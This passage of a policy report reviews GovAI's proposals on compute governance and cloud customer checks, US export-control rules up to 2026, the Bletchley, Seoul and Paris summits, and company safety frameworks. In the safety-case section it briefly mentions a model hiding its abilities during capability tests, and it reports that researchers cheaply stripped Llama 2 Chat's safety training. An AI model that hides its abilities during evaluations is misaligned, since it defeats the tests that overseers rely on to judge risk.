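2. The cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already does for billing. Warnings might go off at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the company verifies its identity, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and asks what the compute is for. It cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check.
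4. The company reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Warning signs include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's best models need.
5. The government can order the company to pause or stop the service.

Egan and Heim also took two warnings from banking. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise split a project between several cloud companies. The companies would have to share information to notice, which competition law might prevent. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

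*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. They would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell the government, and deny compute to those who break the rules. Verification is the difficult part because cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code or data. They can still see how many chips a customer uses, how the chips communicate and how much power they draw. In one experiment, software used such measurements to classify AI workloads into ten types with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim, Fist and colleagues think even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. The customers in the experiment were also not trying to hide anything.

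The table sets these proposals beside the duties in the 2023 executive order. The Commerce Department would collect the reports in every case.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | At what size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Cloud companies | Customers that match a high-risk profile | About the training compute of GPT-4 |
| 2023 order | AI developers | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
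| 2023 order | Owners of computing clusters | Location and total computing power | 10^20 operations a second |
| 2023 order | Cloud companies | Foreign customers training a large model | 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of the size above |
| Heim and colleagues' extension | Cloud companies | American customers as well | Frontier scale |

The order's two conditions for foreign customers left a gap. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100 chips to reach 10^20 operations a second at peak speed. Heim and colleagues put the number needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 60,000, but at the 34 per cent efficiency they assume, about 40,000 would be enough. By either estimate, a foreign customer could have passed the training threshold on a cluster too small to meet the speed condition.

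Another weakness is that some leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues say the duties should also cover a company's internal use of compute, but a company's checks on itself are much less reliable than a supplier's checks on a customer.

### Are thresholds measuring the right thing?

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as algorithms improve. If it halved annually, within two years a developer could reproduce the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the EU's threshold would no longer cover it. Large training runs would also be harder to detect if developers got better at splitting them between several data centres.

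Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, replied that better algorithms let more people reach an existing level of ability, but also let the companies with the most compute move further ahead. New dangers should therefore tend to appear first in a few large companies that a regulator can find. Sastry and colleagues add that governments could use this lead to build defences, for instance by allocating compute to cybersecurity and biosecurity work. This is a good answer if the danger comes from having the best model, but if a fixed level of ability is enough to make a biological weapon, compute governance only delays the day when many people reach that level.

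Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before, and developers can improve a finished model with better data or tools using little extra compute. Governments had also given little evidence for the numbers they chose. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

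Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Compute governance can't address such cases. They defend training compute as a rough proxy for the risk of large general-purpose models, to be replaced by direct tests of capability as those tests improve. Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly argued in 2024 that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not by itself determine what their developers must do.

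The EU's law partly follows this approach. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold or change the threshold itself. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a threshold used as the only test.

Toby Ord, who sat on GovAI's board, raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers had found that models give better answers when more compute is spent on inference, the running of a trained model. A model below a training threshold might therefore match one above it if its user pays for enough inference. Egan and Heim had left inference out of their scheme. Ord's argument weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for compute governance as a whole, because heavy inference also needs chips. Anyone who steals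 a model that relies on heavy inference gains less from it without a data centre to run it on.

Fixed thresholds will also catch many more models as spending grows. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and GovAI's Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90 per cent confidence ranges). A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a model that was still dangerous could be released from scrutiny because a rival had built a bigger one.

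### Privacy and concentrated power

Howard, whose attack on frontier regulation also concerned surveillance of the world's computers, is one of the critics that Sastry and colleagues cite on privacy and centralised power. They accept that records of computing could expose private lives and trade secrets, and that a central store of such records would attract spies. Officials who control compute could use it to suppress dissent or favour well-connected companies. The paper proposes five guardrails:

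- leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone
- use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that tells the regulator only whether a customer complied
- control compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to put right afterwards
- review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year
- write legal safeguards into the system, including public consultation and protection for whistleblowers

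The first of these guardrails does the most to protect ordinary people. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. It puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP of cloud compute at no less than $100m, which is too low because the calculation is for a model of GPT-4's size. At the same rates, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $500m. But this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and the guardrails are much less reassuring about concentrated power, because a government that wanted to abuse a chip register or a compute reserve could also change the rules that restrained it.

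### From the executive order to the 2026 rule on remote access

The idea of identifying customers was older than GovAI's paper. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, as a defence against cyberattacks, and Microsoft called for a know-your-customer scheme for AI before Egan and Heim did. Their paper came out in October 2023, the same month as Biden's order, so the order is weak evidence of their influence.

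The department proposed a rule to carry out these orders in early 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify all foreign customers, not only those training AI, and to report large training runs. Critics of the requirement to identify all foreign customers said it would do little against cyberattacks, invade privacy and discourage those customers from using American cloud companies. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

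On 13 January 2025, the outgoing administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January, which removed the legal basis for its reporting thresholds. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. California's 2025 law kept the order's 10^26 figure.

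The US government then returned to cloud computing through export controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that in January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires a list of remote users in China and seven other places, and know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. In May BIS confirmed that its chip licence requirements also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

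A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

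"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Training the model in the example on that many chips would take nearly four years. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a job.

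In 2023 Egan and Heim had pointed out the gap that this rule addresses, which was that Chinese companies could rent the controlled chips they were barred from buying. They advised against a blanket ban, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own. They also preferred renting to selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall an exported chip. They proposed requiring a licence for large amounts of compute only when the customer was on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations, and using customer checks to learn whether more restrictions were needed.

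The 2026 rule likewise uses licences and a size limit, but it applies to every company headquartered in the countries concerned, and its limit is far below the scale of a GPT-4 training run. It is closer to the broad control that Egan and Heim warned against than to the narrow control they recommended. The decision in January to consider selling H200s to China also fits badly with their view that renting is safer.

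BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and did not mention GovAI. GovAI had sent the Commerce Department comments on export controls, so officials could have known its views. But members of Congress had introduced a bill against Chinese remote access in July 2023, before Egan and Heim published. The rule's partial resemblance to their advice is no evidence that the advice led to it.

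## Advice on the Bletchley and Seoul summits and on company safety commitments

GovAI's plans for regulation depended on new laws, which take years to pass. The international AI summits gave governments a faster way to get commitments from AI companies, and GovAI's researchers published advice before each of the first three. Much of what they suggested later happened, but many other people wanted the same things, so this doesn't prove that GovAI influenced the outcomes.

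The two tables below therefore use three labels. "Documented influence" requires a record that traces an outcome to GovAI's advice. "Agreement in content" means the outcome resembles the advice, and "neither" means it doesn't.

### Bletchley, November 2023

In July 2023, two months before the British government set out its objectives for the summit, Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* collected ideas from a small expert workshop. GovAI had organised the workshop without government involvement, and the post was not a consensus statement. The table compares the post's suggestions with two UK government documents from 2023, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* and *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*.

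| Suggestion | Outcome | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement that extreme AI risks are a global priority | 28 countries and the EU warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Agreement in content |
| First steps towards new international institutions | Governments backed a scientific report and a research network, but founded no international body | Partial agreement in content |
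| A showcase for British policy, including plans for licensing | Britain launched AISI, but no licensing regime | Partial agreement in content |
| Promises from companies, such as pausing development after certain test results | Seven companies published safety policies, and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models | Partial agreement in content |
| Better understanding of the risks | Britain published a discussion paper on frontier AI | Agreement in content |
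| Regular further summits | South Korea and France agreed to host the next two | Agreement in content |
| An invitation to China, which several participants favoured and one opposed | China attended and signed the Declaration | Agreement in content |

No row qualifies as "documented influence". GovAI reports that it wrote memos for British policymakers, spoke at the summit and lent staff to DSIT, but it does not report which recommendations officials took up. The government told the UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit. Garfinkel and Heim's list was also so broad that any successful summit would have matched some of it. Their more specific ideas for companies, such as spending a minimum share of resources on safety, did not become commitments at Bletchley.

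Whether to invite China was the hardest question in the post. Those in favor argued that the G7 and the OECD would leave it out by default, and that it would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. Others worried that governments would speak less freely or lose interest if China attended. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could ease that problem, and the summit worked somewhat like this. China signed the Declaration on the first day, but it was not among the ten countries and the EU that the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as backing the plan for testing new models.

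Critics thought the agenda was too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that overly technical definitions of AI safety would miss many important harms, and that the summit should cover the full range of harms from all types of AI. More than 100 organisations wrote in an open letter, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a handful of big technology companies gained power. The Institute's criticism could also be made of Garfinkel and Heim's advice, since their minimum goal was a statement about extreme risks.

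The organisers replied in the Chair's Summary that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. The summit included a session on election disruption, bias and inequality, and AISI's remit covered bias and misinformation. The reply is reasonable on which topics were covered, but weaker on who held power. The organisers cited earlier discussions with a wider group, hosted by bodies such as the Royal Society, but only about 150 people attended the summit, and the companies' promises on testing were voluntary.

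In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, DSIT replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### Seoul, May 2024

In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues considered Bletchley largely a success but warned that international forums often decline into routine. They wanted companies to keep improving their safety policies, share new versions at each summit and commit explicitly to following them. They particularly favoured capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards or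 stop.

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

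The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. The companies also promised to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them
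- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so
- assign staff and resources to the work, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it

The promise to stop is strong, but each company chooses the threshold that triggers it. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details and may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The Commitments give nobody the power to inspect a company or penalise it.

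| Suggestion before Seoul | Outcome | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Present early findings of the international scientific report | The interim report came out at the summit | Agreement in content |
| Involve more companies from outside the US and UK | Seven of the first 16 signatories | Agreement in content |
| Have companies commit to capability thresholds | All 16 promised thresholds, though they could base them on other measures of risk | Agreement in content |
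| Have companies follow their policies and update them at each summit | They promised to follow the Commitments and publish by the next summit, but not to report at every later one | Partial agreement in content |
| Set up a working group on new international institutions | Governments agreed on a network of national safety institutes instead | Neither |

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quoted Garfinkel calling the Commitments "a crucial and historic step forward". It also quoted many company executives and academics, so his inclusion suggests that GovAI was well regarded, not that it helped write the Commitments. The idea of thresholds came from two earlier company policies that Garfinkel and colleagues named as their models: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and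 OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework.

Governments were less united than the companies. Ten countries and the EU added innovation and inclusivity to the summit's aims in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, but China did not join the declaration.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks from its models it will not accept and how it will avoid them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. A company may use a single framework for years but need a new safety case for each major model, and the framework can require that safety case before release.

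Before either summit, GovAI had begun to study what companies should promise. In 2023, GovAI's Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Fifty-one replied, or 55 per cent, and on average they agreed with all 50 practices. About 98 per cent supported risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

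Such high agreement helps show a company that a practice is not eccentric. But the researchers chose whom to invite, nearly half did not reply, and it is easy to support "audits" when nobody has specified who does the audit or what happens after a bad result. GovAI says the findings circulated widely among policymakers in the EU and UK. They also influenced *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which included many of the practices in its grading criteria.

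After Seoul, GovAI researchers designed a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework's measures would work. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company can and will carry them out, and whether the responsible staff have enough authority. Transparency and external scrutiny concern what outsiders can check.

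The rubric's designers did not grade any company, but OpenAI's framework shows how the external scrutiny criterion might be applied. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI requires independent security audits for models that reach its "High" capability level but gives no such detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. The company will have outsiders test its safeguards only if it considers this necessary and good testers are available, and it does not promise to let them report without interference. These commitments provide some scrutiny but fall well short of an A. It is harder to say whether they deserve a B or a D, and this is the rubric's main weakness. As Stelling and colleagues point out, such broad criteria leave open which practices would satisfy them.

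GovAI also worked with AISI on safety cases, which other dangerous industries already use. One joint paper gave a template for a "cyber inability" argument, that a model is safe to deploy because it is not good enough at hacking to increase the danger much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. List the ways in which an attacker could use the model to do serious damage.
2. For each one, choose test tasks that the model would have to manage if it could really help.
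3. Give the model the tools and prompting that a capable attacker would use, and run the tests.
4. If it fails, argue from the failures to the claim that it could not help with the real attack.

Writing the argument out exposes its weak points. The developer may have missed a kind of attack, tested the model badly, or failed to notice that the model was hiding its abilities. An inability argument also stops working once a model is capable of causing the harm. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will work, which is much harder to demonstrate.

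In November 2024, three months before the deadline set at Seoul, GovAI and AISI held a conference on the Commitments. About 100 people from the signatory companies, universities and civil society attended, and researchers presented 51 papers. GovAI also gave some companies private feedback on their frameworks. GovAI does not name the companies or describe what they changed, so the feedback's effect on the published frameworks is unknown.

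### Did the companies keep their promises?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, and Magic and Nvidia had signed later. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had frameworks anyway. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is good evidence that the Commitments influenced them.

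Progress then stalled. In November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that, of these eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and told Mistral to publish a full one.

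The published frameworks were also thin. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science can't explain all of the low marks. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

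The Future of Life Institute gave companies letter grades, using a panel of seven experts that included GovAI's Robert Trager. For safety frameworks, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades are not comparable with SaferAI's percentages, though they look more generous. Both organizations ranked Anthropic first and found that companies had weakened their promises.

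Some of that weakening involves competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A respectable argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint protects few people if a dangerous ability is already on the market, as GovAI acknowledged in its 2023 paper. But if each new release raised the risk by 10 per cent over what rivals already offered, ten releases in a row would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level, without any company feeling that it had done much. In a 2025 paper on these clauses, GovAI's researchers raised concerns about letting companies lower their safeguards in this way.

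Such clauses also fit poorly with the promise made at Seoul, which has no exception for what competitors do. A company could avoid this conflict by defining its threshold relative to rival models, since the Commitments let it choose the measure. Meta's framework comes close to doing this, because its promise to stop development applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In a survey that GovAI ran with the OECD, experts generally agreed that several parties should set thresholds, not just the developer.

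Another GovAI paper from 2025 proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an independent body checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer might read internal documents and interview staff, then publish a summary. Reviews cost money and could leak secrets, though the paper suggested that practices from other industries could reduce these problems. A review would catch a company that skipped a promised test, but it would not address promises that were too weak from the start or that the company had quietly rewritten before the review.

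The larger problem now is that companies are rewriting their safety policies. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that SaferAI graded committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 later that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse version 3.0's retreat from the commitment to pause, and reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The Commitments allow companies to revise their approach, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But a promise to pause provides much less assurance if the company can remove it as its models approach the threshold.

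The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies, was more critical in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). It found that companies tended not to keep commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. The Commitments did get most signatories to publish a framework, but there is much less evidence that they made companies act against their commercial interests.

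### Paris, and two years after Bletchley

In January 2025, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues set three tests for the Paris summit that February: securing the future of the summit series, bringing in senior figures from both the United States and China, and showing progress on earlier promises. They thought that, given the change of government in Washington, preserving existing commitments might matter more than adding new ones. In another GovAI post, *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco advised the organisers to concentrate on advanced AI and stay close to the work of the national safety institutes.

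Paris partly met the first test, because India agreed to host the next summit, in February 2026. Senior figures from both powers came, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which China signed. The new frameworks were real progress on earlier promises. Velasco's advice on focus had little chance of being followed, because France had already planned five tracks, and safety was part of one of them. GovAI held a private reception in Paris on the role of third parties in safety frameworks, the subject of its later paper on compliance reviews.

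On 10 November 2025, GovAI held an event on the two years since Bletchley. Besides the AI minister and Jade Leung, the speakers were Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic joined a panel with Marc Warner, head of the British company Faculty AI, and Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI. By then the EU and California had written safety frameworks into law. GovAI planned for much of its work on frameworks in 2026 to help companies comply with such laws.
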